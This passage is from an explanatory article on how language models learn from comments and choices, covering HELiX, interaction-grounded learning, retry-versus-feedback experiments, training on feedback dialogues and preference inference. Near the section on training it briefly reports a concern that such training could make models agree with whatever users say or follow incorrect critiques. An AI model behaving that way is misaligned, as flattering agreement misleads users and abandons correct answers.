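The result depends on the verifier as well as the comments. The inequality fails if the verifier can't extract what the learner needs from a comment, even when the comment contains it. It also fails when comments leave out something that affects the reward. If a teacher comments only on spelling but grades the argument, two hypotheses about what makes a good argument can predict the same comments but different grades.

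Comments can also be accurate and detailed but about the wrong thing. In *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback*, Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire (2024) study a teacher who gives the instruction that would have fitted the response. If someone asks a robot to go to the kitchen and it goes to the garage, the teacher says "go to the garage". This tells the robot what it did, but not where the kitchen is. They prove that, in general, the regret of any method here must grow with the number of possible responses. Their method avoids this when a few shared features link instructions to responses, so that learning the way to the garage also helps the robot find the kitchen.

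The inequality is sufficient for learning but not necessary. Suppose a friend answers every restaurant suggestion with "The best place is the Thai one on the corner". This doesn't indicate how good the other restaurants are, so their rewards remain uncertain no matter how often the friend repeats it. The transfer eluder dimension is infinite, but anyone who trusts the friend can choose the best restaurant after one comment.

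Xu and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind. A finite dimension helps guarantee that learning is possible, but learning can still be easy when the dimension is infinite. In the code example, feedback that gives the full solution has a dimension of 1 because every other code has a reward of 0, so naming the right code reveals all the rewards. The friend's comment reveals only which restaurant is best. Finding a measure that classifies both cases as easy is still an open problem.

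### Keep what fits, then act

The learning algorithm in the paper, HELiX (Hypothesis Elimination using Language-informed Exploration), starts with a random action and then repeats these steps:

1. It keeps the hypotheses whose average penalty so far is close to the lowest.
2. If some action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, it takes that action.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest reward that any remaining hypothesis predicts.

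Step 2 solves the restaurant problem, because every hypothesis that fits the friend's comment leads to the same choice, the Thai place. It also solves the coin game. Under all three hypotheses, tails is at least as likely as heads, so the player can always guess tails without knowing which hypothesis is true.

Step 3 is optimistic in the same way as the UCB rule for slot machines. The learner gets a high reward if the optimistic hypothesis is right, and discriminative comments will provide evidence against it if it is wrong.

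A real task has too many hypotheses to list, so in the practical version a language model proposes a few that seem to fit the comments, along with a good action for each. A language model judge then scores every action from 0 to 1 under every hypothesis.

For example, suppose a user has rejected a three-hour war film as "a bit much". The scores might be:

| Hypothesis | Two-hour comedy | 80-minute thriller | Nature documentary |
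|---|---|---|---|
| The user wants something funny | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| The user wants something short | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| The user wants no violence | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

No film has the top score in every row, so HELiX recommends the thriller, which has the highest score in the table. But the thriller also has the lowest average score, 0.43, compared with 0.73 for the comedy. Suppose the user replies, "At least it was short, but I don't want to watch people getting killed." This counts against the second hypothesis. If the other scores stay the same, the comedy has the top score in both remaining rows, tied with the documentary in one, so HELiX recommends the comedy.

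Xu and colleagues prove that the regret of the theoretical version over T attempts is at most of order

T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √d,

leaving out some slowly growing factors. Here d is the transfer eluder dimension, and N is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart. Dividing by T shows that the average regret per attempt shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/4). It therefore approaches zero, but halving the bound takes about 16 times as many attempts. If the reward is a known function of the comment and the penalty is a squared error, the total is of order √T, and halving the average takes about four times as many.

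The guarantee is of little use for short tasks. Over 20 attempts, regret can't exceed 20, because each reward is between 0 and 1. With the constants from the proof, the bound for 20 attempts is well above 20 even when d is 1. The bound drops below the maximum possible regret only after more than 8,000 attempts. The practical version has no such guarantee, because it uses a few sampled hypotheses instead of all those that fit.

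### Battleship and Minesweeper

Xu and colleagues tested the practical version on two games with Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, a 2024 model that is now several generations old. In Battleship, the agent has 20 turns to sink three hidden ships. After each shot, it learns whether it hit, which ship, and what the board looks like so far. In Minesweeper, it has 20 turns to uncover every safe square without hitting a mine. The researchers scored play with points the agent never saw, such as 0.5 for hitting a ship without sinking it.

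The paper compares HELiX with an agent that writes down one line of reasoning and takes one action. HELiX collected more reward in both games, by a large margin in Minesweeper. It also did better than a version without step 2, so looking for agreement helped. The paper shows these results as curves and doesn't state the final scores.

The test was small, with only 20 boards in Battleship. HELiX worked with three hypotheses at a time and used about four times as many tokens as the simpler agent (2.8 million compared with 0.7 million in Battleship), so some of its advantage could come from the extra computation. A fairer comparison would give the simpler agent the same number of tokens, for example by letting it propose several moves and vote.

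The comments were also unusually easy to interpret. A program produced them, so they were always accurate, and the word "hit" almost reveals the hidden reward. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how to explore than about whether vague or mistaken comments from people can replace a reward.

### The theory still needs a judge

The theory's main weakness is that it assumes the learner already has the reward mapping. In practice, a language model supplies this mapping by turning "the user wants something funny" into a score for each film. The comments help the learner decide which hypothesis to believe, but the score still comes from a model's judgement, as it does in self-scoring.

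However, the judge's task is often easier than in self-scoring, because the judge has a hypothesis about what the user wants. It is easier to decide whether a film suits someone who wants something funny than whether it suits a stranger. How much easier depends on how complete the hypothesis is. In the theory, a hypothesis determines every reward, but if the hypothesis is only "The user wants something funny", the judge still has to guess which comedies this user would enjoy.

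Xu and colleagues reply that the mapping can be approximate. If its rewards are never off by more than δ, the extra regret over T attempts is at most of order δT. But the bound per attempt doesn't shrink with experience. With δ = 0.1, the proof allows an extra loss of up to 0.2 per attempt, or 20 over 100 attempts. Errors in the verifier can add even more loss, since an average error of Δ adds a loss of order √Δ per attempt. Without the true rewards, a user also can't measure δ directly.

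In the experiments, the judge's scores weren't quite the rewards that the theory describes. The judge was asked whether each action was "aligned with the hypothesis", and some hypotheses already recommended a particular move. In one example from Battleship, the hypothesis was that a ship two squares long might lie near square A5, which would be worth checking. The judge gave A5 a score of 1.0 and two other squares 0.3 and 0.1. A5 did fit the hypothesis, but according to the paper's description of the game, the ships are three, four and five squares long. The hypothesis therefore couldn't be true and should have been ruled out before the judge used it to score moves.

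It got that far because the practical version has no separate verifier and relies on the model to propose only hypotheses that fit the comments. Xu and colleagues say that explicit checks would require more calls to the model and usually make no difference. They also checked ten Battleship games by hand and found the true hypothesis among the proposals at about 96% of steps. But if the hypotheses are partial guesses like the one about A5, this is a weaker condition than having a full description of the board among the proposals.

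Optimism is also less useful for choosing between hypotheses with this judge, because the model proposes each action as the best one for the hypothesis behind it, so most hypotheses have an action that scores close to 1. When the top scores are tied, HELiX takes the action that the model listed first, which may be its original favorite. A variant reduces this problem by subtracting the average score of random actions under the same hypothesis. This penalizes vague hypotheses such as "fire anywhere", under which every action looks good. The variant did better than standard HELiX in both games.

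Li and colleagues tested more directly what happens when a language model checks the comments. On a film recommendation task, they replaced the fixed rules that detected contradictions with a language model. The share of runs in which TRACE ever found an acceptable recommendation fell from 57% to 21%. This version of TRACE doesn't learn the names of violated requirements, so it relied entirely on detecting contradictions.

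TRACE is less affected by misreading which requirement a comment is about, because it tests a requirement before accepting it. It makes several recommendations that meet the proposed requirement and rejects the requirement if any comment on them contradicts it. If each recommendation made under a wrong requirement has a 40% chance of drawing a contradicting comment, the wrong requirement survives five tests with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

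When the researchers replaced half of the requirements that TRACE read from the comments with wrong ones, its success rate fell from 90% to 60%. For the best method that accepted requirements immediately, the rate fell from 23% to 8%. The fixed rules for detecting contradictions still worked in this test. Repeated testing can therefore correct a wrong guess about what the user wants, but only if the system can recognize when a later comment contradicts it.

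### Learning what the feedback means

An older approach doesn't assume that the learner understands the feedback. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) consider a learner that receives signals such as gestures or brain activity without knowing which ones mean success. A smart speaker, for example, might have to learn that one user's "hm" means approval and another's means annoyance. While training its policy, the learner also trains a decoder that turns each signal into an estimated reward.

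The difficulty is that a learner could get the meaning backwards. It would then choose bad actions and interpret every complaint as praise. Xie and colleagues avoid this by comparing the policy with random actions. Let p be the share of the policy's actions that are right, p₀ the share of random actions that are right, and J the decoder's average output after right actions minus its average output after wrong ones. If the feedback depends only on whether the action was right, the policy's advantage over random actions in decoded reward is

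(p − p₀) · J.

For a decoder that outputs only 0 or 1, this is the same J as for voted rewards.

Suppose there are ten possible actions and one is right, so p₀ is 0.1. A perfect policy with a perfect decoder has an advantage of (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9. A policy that is always wrong, with a decoder that reads every signal backwards, has an advantage of (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1. A learner that chooses the larger advantage therefore finds the correct meaning of the signals. With two actions, p₀ is 0.5 and both advantages are 0.5, so the learner can't tell which meaning is correct.

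Xie and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. The learner guessed the digit and received another image as feedback, a handwritten 1 if the guess was right and a 0 if it was wrong. Nobody told it what these images meant. After 60,000 examples, it classified 82.2% of digits correctly, compared with 85.6% for a learner that saw the true reward and 90.6% for one that saw the correct labels.

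However, the decoder keeps only the reward. In the five-digit code example, it would turn "The second digit should be 7" into a reward of 0 and discard the correction. The learner would need up to 100,000 guesses instead of six. Xu and colleagues regard this loss as the main difference from their theory, in which the learner can use whatever the verifier extracts from the comment.

The assumption that feedback depends only on the reward also rules out most comments in words, since people usually mention what they are commenting on. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) lets the feedback depend on the action as well as the reward. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to tasks with several steps, such as conversations, in which users may react differently to the same result.

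*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) uses a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as a decoder that estimates the reward from a question, an answer and a written comment. The average decoded reward stayed below the average true reward, as the theory predicts, and the policy improved by learning from the decoded reward. But the method trained the decoder on 10,000 rounds of feedback before it began learning the policy. A single conversation provides far fewer comments, so a model learning in context must rely mostly on what it already knows about how people express approval and disapproval.

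## Do models act on comments in practice?

HELiX explicitly works out which hypotheses fit a comment. In ordinary use, the harness adds the comment to the context and prompts the model to try again. If the next answer is right, the model may have used the comment, or it may only have benefited from another attempt. To measure the effect of comments, researchers need a baseline in which the model gets the same number of attempts but no comments.

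### Comments and plain retries

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with thirteen open-weight models (ones anyone can download), with between 1 billion and 120 billion weights. One model, the student, attempts a problem. If the answer is wrong, a teacher model reads the attempt and comments on the most important mistake without revealing the answer. The student then revises its answer, and has up to ten attempts in total. The study paired each model as student with every model as teacher, including itself.

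There were four sets of tasks: Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics), Codeforces (competitive programming), Linguini (language puzzles that require learning new rules) and ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples). The table gives the average percentage of problems that students solved within ten attempts:

| Tasks | Plain retries | Comments from the same model | Comments from the best teacher |
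|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 43.9 | 48.6 | 60.5 |
| Codeforces | 52.8 | 57.0 | 68.7 |
| Linguini | 12.0 | 12.6 | 21.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 18.2 | 26.9 | 33.2 |

Much of the improvement came from plain retries, in which the student was given its previous attempt and an instruction to revise it. On Omni-MATH, for example, students solved about 23% of the problems on their first attempt and 43.9% after ten.

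The scores in the last column are somewhat inflated, because Cupiał and colleagues picked the best teacher for each student after seeing the results. Averaged over all teachers, students solved 52.1% on Omni-MATH, 60.4% on Codeforces and 14.4% on Linguini. A user who picked a teacher at random would therefore have gained about 8 points over plain retries in mathematics and programming, and about 2 on the language puzzles.

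The effect of self-written comments varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On Omni-MATH, six models did better with their own comments than with plain retries, six did worse and one did the same. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 34.4% to 62.9%, while GPT-OSS-120B fell from 67.8% to 61.5%.

### What a comment has to add

Without outside help, a harness can only use comments the model writes itself. These comments are based on the same task, attempt and weights that the student already has. Writing a comment may make the model check its work more carefully, but it adds no outside evidence about the true reward. Numerical scores that the model gives itself have the same limit.

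Self-written comments added 8.7 points on ARC-AGI-1, but this is not a clear exception, because comments there and on Codeforces carried outside information even when the student wrote them. On both benchmarks, the teacher also saw diagnostics from the verifier, the program that checks the answers. These could include how many tests a program had passed or how a grid differed from the right one.

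Part of the ARC-AGI-1 gain also can't come from comments. Gemma4-31B solved 53.3% of the puzzles on its first attempt in the runs with self-written comments, but only 10.5% in the runs with plain retries. There were no comments yet, so something else must have differed between the runs. Without this model, the advantage of self-written comments shrinks to about 5 points.

Even the plain retries included a true reward, because the verifier ended each episode as soon as the answer was right. A request to revise therefore always meant that the last answer was wrong. A user without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop and might ask the model to revise a correct answer, so all the figures in the table are probably higher than such a user could expect.

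Outside information helps most when the teacher can't work out the mistake by itself. In a smaller test with four Gemma4 models, Cupiał and colleagues gave the teacher the right answer. This raised the share of solved problems from 19.5% to 46.3% on Linguini, but only from 36.2% to 40.8% on ARC-AGI-1.

Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, found a similar pattern in newer models. They used tasks that require reasoning with specialist knowledge, each with a list of requirements for a good answer. The table shows what share of the requirements that a model missed on its first attempt it met in its best later attempt, for five models with 30 tasks each:

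| What the model gets before a new attempt | Missed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its earlier answers | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the verdict that they failed | 34.4% |
| Comments from a critic that hasn't seen the requirements | 36.8% |
| Comments from a critic that has seen the requirements | 73.8% |

Comments from the uninformed critic were no more useful than starting over. Comments from the informed critic doubled the share of repairs, but they did so by putting part of the answer key into words.

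A verdict without an explanation can be enough for a model to improve if it can work out why its attempt failed. On two sets of programming problems, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 that its code had failed raised its solve rate by 17 to 26 percentage points over independent attempts. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, the verdict changed the solve rate by at most 3.3 points.

A good comment also helps a model more than the verdict it implies would on its own. In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), models translated ordinary sentences into a formal language for requirements over time. Across four models, accuracy was 9.6 to 26.5 points higher with comments that pointed to the error than with a generic message to try again. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that a small model successfully revised 77.9% of deliberately damaged answers with a comment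 and 42.7% without one. A larger model successfully revised 95.6% with a comment and 86.3% without one. However, success in that study meant fixing the problem named in the comment, which favors the model that saw it, since a model without the comment may have improved something else.

### Students differ more than teachers

In the experiments by Cupiał and colleagues, improvement depended much more on the student model than on the teacher model. Depending on the task, the choice of student explained between 80% and 96% of the variation in improvement across pairs, while the choice of teacher explained between 1% and 13%.

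These percentages overstate how much the ability to use comments matters, because the measured improvement includes what the student would have gained from plain retries. The students also ranged from very weak to strong, and a model with 1 billion weights solves almost no ARC-AGI-1 puzzles regardless of what its teacher writes. The choice of teacher still mattered, since the gap between the best and worst teacher for a given student averaged 16 points on Omni-MATH and 9 on ARC-AGI-1.

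A model's success rate on its first attempt is a poor predictor of how well it uses comments. On Codeforces, GPT-OSS-120B solved 68.3% of the problems on its first attempt and about 81% within ten attempts. Gemma4-31B rose from 57.5% to 91.1%, so it went on to solve about four fifths of the problems it had first failed, compared with two fifths for GPT-OSS-120B. In roughly 30% to 41% of the comparisons between teachers, students did better with the teacher that solved fewer problems itself.

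Yen and colleagues separated the two abilities more directly by comparing the gain from four more independent attempts to the gain from four more attempts with feedback, for 26 combinations of model and task set. The correlation was −0.08, so models that benefited more from extra attempts didn't tend to benefit more from feedback. With only 26 combinations, a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible.

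In the student-teacher experiments, the first five attempts accounted for 71% to 87% of the total gain, depending on the task, and the second attempt alone for 31% to 58%. Some of this early gain may have come from students correcting the format of their answers rather than their reasoning.

### When models ignore accurate comments

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make comments as useful as possible. GPT-4.1 mini wrote them with access to the right answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. A filter removed the final answer from each comment, and the solver had up to ten rounds to correct its mistakes.

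Detailed comments helped a lot. With them, Llama-4-Maverick solved 22 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (73.3%), compared with 14 when it was told only that its answers were wrong. But every solver stopped improving before it had solved all the problems for which the comments were good enough. On AIME, even the best solvers fell 15 to 25 percentage points short.

Another model, o4-mini, sorted the remaining errors of Claude 3.7 on four tests. Depending on the test, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to Claude failing to apply clear and accurate comments, and human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of its labels. This category includes both comments that the model ignored and comments that it tried to follow but couldn't. Models do seem to ignore some comments. On multiple-choice questions, they often kept returning to the same one or two options after being told that those were wrong, although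 trying each option in turn would have led them to the right one.

The failures weren't clearly related to how confident the model was, how familiar the topic was or how many steps the problem needed, and different models got stuck on different questions. Drawing 25 answers each time and excluding those already known to be wrong raised accuracy but didn't close the gap.

Copying probably contributes, and it also affected models that learned from numerical rewards. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that issue commands to software tools. After a command failed, the models repeated it exactly in 19% of cases, even though they had never chosen it before it appeared in the context. Most of this effect came from having the failed command in the context, and the error message did little to counteract it.

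More capable models also repeated themselves less often in the programming tests by Yen and colleagues. 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to its previous attempt, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one case, the feedback showed that the tests called a function named "any_account_below_zero", but Qwen had used a different name. On its fourth attempt, Qwen wrote that the names didn't match but still kept the old one. Sonnet changed the name and passed the tests.

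Yen and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 check 842 revisions against the feedback. It judged that 44% dealt with every valid request, 34% with some and 22% with none. Many revisions that dealt with every request still failed because they broke a requirement the previous attempt had met.

If old mistakes in the context are part of the problem, removing them should help. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, tested this by editing the model's answer directly. An editor replaces the faulty sentence with a corrected one and deletes the text that depends on it, and the model continues writing from there. In an intermediate version, the model receives the same edited answer as a new message, with the whole earlier conversation still in its context. These are the percentages of problems solved after nine revisions:

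| Test and model | Ordinary comments | Edited answer, old conversation kept | Edited answer, old conversation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 86.2 | 85.8 | 92.8 |
| MATH-hard, Gemma-3-4B | 82.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |
| GPQA (science), Qwen2.5-7B | 46.0 | 61.1 | 69.1 |
| GPQA (science), Gemma-3-4B | 27.0 | 51.6 | 53.2 |

Continuing from the edited answer without the old conversation added 1.6 to 8 points. On the science questions, most of the improvement came from the edits. GPT-5-mini, a much stronger model than the students, wrote these edits, so part of the gain came from GPT-5-mini.

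### Training models to use comments

Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, treat the use of comments as a skill that a model can learn. Their method turns any problem with a checkable answer into a dialogue:

1. The student attempts the problem.
2. If the answer is wrong, the teacher comments on it. The teacher can be the same model as the student, but it sees extra information such as the solution or the results of hidden tests.
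3. The student tries again, and the dialogue continues until it succeeds or runs out of turns.
4. The student gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and reinforcement learning updates its weights.

After training, the weights stay fixed and the model learns from comments in its context, much as the RL² network learned from rewards.

The researchers first tested Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5 without this training. All of them still failed many hard problems in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning after several rounds of comments. In one example, a teacher told Gemini 2.5 Flash which assumption in its solution of a differential equation was probably wrong, but the model kept its answer. After a second, more detailed comment, it repeated the answer without any written reasoning.

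Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematical dialogues brought it close to the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2, a set of advanced mathematics problems. The training also helped on other kinds of tasks. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the model on mathematics problems with only one attempt each. These are some of the scores:

| Task | Before training | Trained on single attempts | Trained on dialogues |
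|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI, with a teacher | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces, with a teacher | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini, with a teacher | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |
| Finding a way through a maze | 75.0 | 78.4 | 87.5 |
| Only Connect Wall, a puzzle | 53.0 | 44.8 | 72.0 |
| Decoding a circuit | 17.9 | 31.9 | 26.4 |
| Editing code | 21.3 | 12.2 | 18.7 |

The last four tasks come from a group of ten that take several turns but have no teacher. The average over all ten rose from 46.9 to 51.7.

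The comparison with single attempts suggests that the gains didn't just come from more practice in mathematics. But these tests had no baseline with plain retries, so the trained model may have improved partly because it repeated itself less. In another experiment, Klissarov and colleagues trained the student to predict the teacher's comments as well. The student then commented on its own attempts without seeing the solutions, and did better than a model with an informed teacher. So with suitable training, self-written comments may help more than the experiments with untrained models suggest.

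A companion paper, *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026), found that the skill transfers between mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning on new dialogues worked much better than training the model to imitate its own successful ones. The trained models also did better when a problem's details arrived over several turns. To make them ask for missing details more often, the researchers first trained them on dialogues in which useful questions replaced some of the wrong answers. By asking good questions, a model can get outside information that it could not get by scoring itself.

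These methods still need true rewards, but during training rather than use. They may also teach the student to change its answer whenever it receives a comment, because the teacher in these dialogues comments only on wrong answers. This habit is unsafe when rewards are estimated. In TR-ICRL, for example, a wrong majority can lead the harness to criticize correct answers, and a model trained this way might give them up more readily. Klissarov and colleagues raise the related concern that the training could encourage models to agree with whatever users say. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow incorrect ones.

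### Training on words without a score

Training on dialogues still reduces each conversation to a reward of 0 or 1. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, train on the comments themselves. Their model, a feedback-conditional policy, learns to predict which answer o to an instruction x would have received a given comment c. The ideal result is

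π(o | x, c) ∝ π₀(o | x) · p(c | x, o),

where π₀ is the original model and p(c | x, o) is the probability that the answer would receive this comment. To get a good answer, the user puts a positive comment such as "correct and clear" in front of the question.

Suppose the original model is right 20% of the time, and a reviewer praises 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then 18% of all answers are right and praised, and 8% are wrong and praised. A model that perfectly imitated the praised answers would be right 18/26, or 69%, of the time. If the reviewer praised right and wrong answers equally often, asking for a praised answer wouldn't improve accuracy.

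The method starts with answers from the original model and comments from GPT-5-nano. The model then writes new answers meant to earn praise, gets new comments on them and trains on those. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 27.0% to 38.7%. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, reached 38.4% using numerical scores from GPT-5-nano.

The trained model responds to the comment in its prompt. On MATH-500, a version trained only on the original answers answered 68.5% of problems correctly with a positive comment and 17.1% with a very negative one. An ordinary instruction-trained version of Qwen scored about 76% to 77% with either comment. The comment describes the answer the user wants rather than a mistake in an earlier attempt, so this result doesn't show that the model would be better at revising its work.

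The method also uses some scores. To build the first set of training data, the researchers kept only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and chose one right and one wrong answer to each, which required knowing the right answers. They also used GPT-5-nano's numerical scores to select the positive comments. Training on the comments still has some advantage over training only on better answers. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) reports that agents learned more from corrected actions with an expert's critiques than from corrected actions alone.

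Luo, Liu and colleagues also compared detailed reviews with casual remarks a user might make, such as "I'm not completely sure about the logic". In a smaller version of the experiment, average accuracy rose from the original 27.0% to 35.3% with the reviews and 32.8% with the casual remarks. But GPT-5-nano wrote the casual remarks too, and real users may be less consistent or say nothing.

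## Can a reward be inferred from what people choose and ask for?

Even when people don't comment on an answer, they often show what they want by picking one suggestion over another, asking for a change, rephrasing a request or leaving. Inferring a reward from such behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning, because it works backwards from actions to the rewards that would explain them.

### A traveler picks a flight

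Suppose a travel assistant considers two reward functions for a new customer. She wants either a cheap flight or a flight with KLM, and both seem equally likely. The assistant offers three flights:

| Flight | Chance that she picks it if she wants a cheap flight | Chance that she picks it if she wants KLM |
|---|---|---|
| KLM, $200 | 60% | 80% |
| Iberia, $220 | 35% | 10% |
| Iberia, $450 | 5% | 10% |

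She picks the KLM flight. Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier probability of each reward function by the chance of this choice, then divides by the total:

P(wants KLM) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.57.

The choice is weak evidence because the KLM flight was also the cheapest. But suppose she adds, "I'll take the KLM one." Perhaps 90% of people who picked this flight for the airline would put it that way, compared with 20% of those who picked it for the price. The second update is then

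P(wants KLM) = (0.57 × 0.9) / (0.57 × 0.9 + 0.43 × 0.2) = 0.86.

The assistant estimates rewards from these probabilities. If the next choice is between KLM for $400 and Iberia for $150, the estimated rewards are 0.86 for KLM and 0.14 for Iberia. This assumes that the flight she wants earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0.

The percentages in the table are invented. A common way to calculate them is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which assumes that people usually pick the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close:

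P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b)).

In a logistic choice model, if option a has a reward of 2 and option b has a reward of 1, people pick a about 73% of the time. They pick it 50% of the time when the rewards are equal, and about 95% of the time when a's reward is 3 higher. The same model can be used to estimate the difference in reward from people's choices. If someone picks a in 73 out of 100 choices, the estimated difference is ln(73/27), or about 1.

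### What a request reveals

The words people use to ask for something can reveal more about their preferences than the choice itself. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) studied this with a two-player flight-booking game. The user had a hidden reward function, with a weight between −1 and 1 for each of eight flight features, such as price and airline. In each round, both players saw three flights. At first the user described the best one, and in later rounds the assistant could either guess or ask for another description. Correct guesses earned points and wrong ones lost them, so users had a reason to reveal preferences that would help in later rounds.

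Earlier methods first worked out which flight a request referred to and then inferred the reward from that flight. This throws away the difference between "the JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" when both phrases describe the same one. Lin and colleagues instead modeled why a speaker would choose particular words:

p(words | reward, flights) = α · p_action + (1 − α) · p_reward.

Here p_action is the probability of the words if the user only wants to identify the best flight on offer, and p_reward is their probability if the user wants to describe general preferences. The researchers set α to 0.5. Bayes' rule then gives more weight to reward functions that would have made the user likely to say those words.

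They tested each inferred reward function on 1,000 new sets of three flights. Using both the flight and the description, it picked the truly best flight 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% using only the flight and 57.8% using only the description. Random guessing would get 33.3%. Most of the improvement over the earlier approach therefore came from treating the words as a description of preferences. Combining both kinds of evidence added only 1.3 points over the description alone.

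The flights people chose became more useful as evidence of their preferences over several rounds. People kept mentioning the same few features that mattered most to them, while each new choice also gave evidence about other features. The comparison probably understates the value of choices, because the program had to guess the chosen flight from people's words and was right only about 74% of the time. In a real booking system, the user could click on the flight.

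### Do language models learn from choices?

The models in that study were small networks trained for the task. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether general language models can make the same kind of inference in context. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred. There were 624 simulated users with different preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights. The table gives its accuracy in percent:

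| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
| People (for 48 of the users) | 39 | 47 |
| Exact use of Bayes' rule | 58 | 81 |

Most of the models learned little after the first round. Neither asking them to reason step by step nor extending the task to 30 rounds helped much. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models often fall back on simple assumptions, for example that everyone wants the cheapest option. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

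Training helped, especially when the models learned to imitate a program that uses Bayes' rule. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37% without training. After five rounds, it reached 61% when Qiu and colleagues trained it on the users' true choices, and 76% when they trained it on the program's guesses, many of which were wrong. The program's guesses follow from the evidence available at each point, while early in a conversation that evidence isn't enough to determine the true choice. The training also improved recommendations for hotels and for products in an online shop. The trained models still learn about each new user in context.

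Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the trained Gemma models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The model trained on guesses agreed with the Bayesian program's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on true choices. Replacing one of a user's choices with a random one did not significantly change this agreement, but replacing three lowered it.

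### Choosing between videos

Some goals are easier to recognize than to describe. It's hard to write a formula for "jump like a human", but anyone can watch two jumps and say which looks more natural. In-Context Preference Learning, from Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ICPL*, uses such choices to help a language model write reward functions as computer code:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes six reward functions.
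2. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a simulated robot with each one.
3. A person watches a video of each robot and picks the best and the worst.
4. The harness adds the two corresponding reward functions to the context, along with measurements from training, and the model writes six new ones.

This goes on for five rounds. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout, and only the robots' control networks change.

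Picking the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and picking the worst of the remaining five takes four. Five rounds therefore take 45 comparisons, and choosing among the five winners takes four more, for a total of 49. Older methods that learn a reward from comparisons often need thousands.

Yu and colleagues first tested the method with a program that used the true score to make the choices. The language model never saw this score. These are the results for a four-legged robot, a human-shaped robot and a robot hand:

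| Method | Comparisons | Ant | Humanoid | ShadowHand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three older methods | 49 | 5.99 | 3.67 | 0.26 |
| Best of three older methods | 15,000 | 8.54 | 6.16 | 0.32 |
| Language model without feedback | 0 | 9.35 | 8.31 | 9.48 |
| ICPL | 49 | 12.04 | 9.23 | 13.23 |
| Eureka, which gives the model the true score | – | 10.86 | 9.06 | 11.53 |

Even with 1,500 or 15,000 comparisons, the older methods did worse than ICPL on all seven of the harder tasks. The paper therefore reports that ICPL reduces human effort by a factor of at least 30.

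However, much of this saving comes from what the language model already knows. The older methods start from scratch, without a task description or code. In the third row of the table, the language model beat the older methods by writing 30 reward functions without any feedback. The choices account only for the smaller difference between the third and fourth rows. That difference was large for ShadowHand and Ant but modest for Humanoid, and scores varied considerably between runs. The figures are also the best of five runs, selected by the true score, so a user without that score should expect worse results.

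Showing the model the rejected reward function may not matter much. Removing it, together with some of the training measurements, left scores almost the same for Ant and slightly higher for ShadowHand. Scores fell for Humanoid, and they fell by about half on a task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet.

Five volunteers then made the choices on five tasks. The average gain over no feedback was about 18%, compared with 27% for the simulated judge. But much of the volunteers' average comes from one task, a flying robot, where scores varied between runs by far more than the gain. On the other four tasks, the gains were 19%, 13%, 1% and 1%, or about 9% on average.

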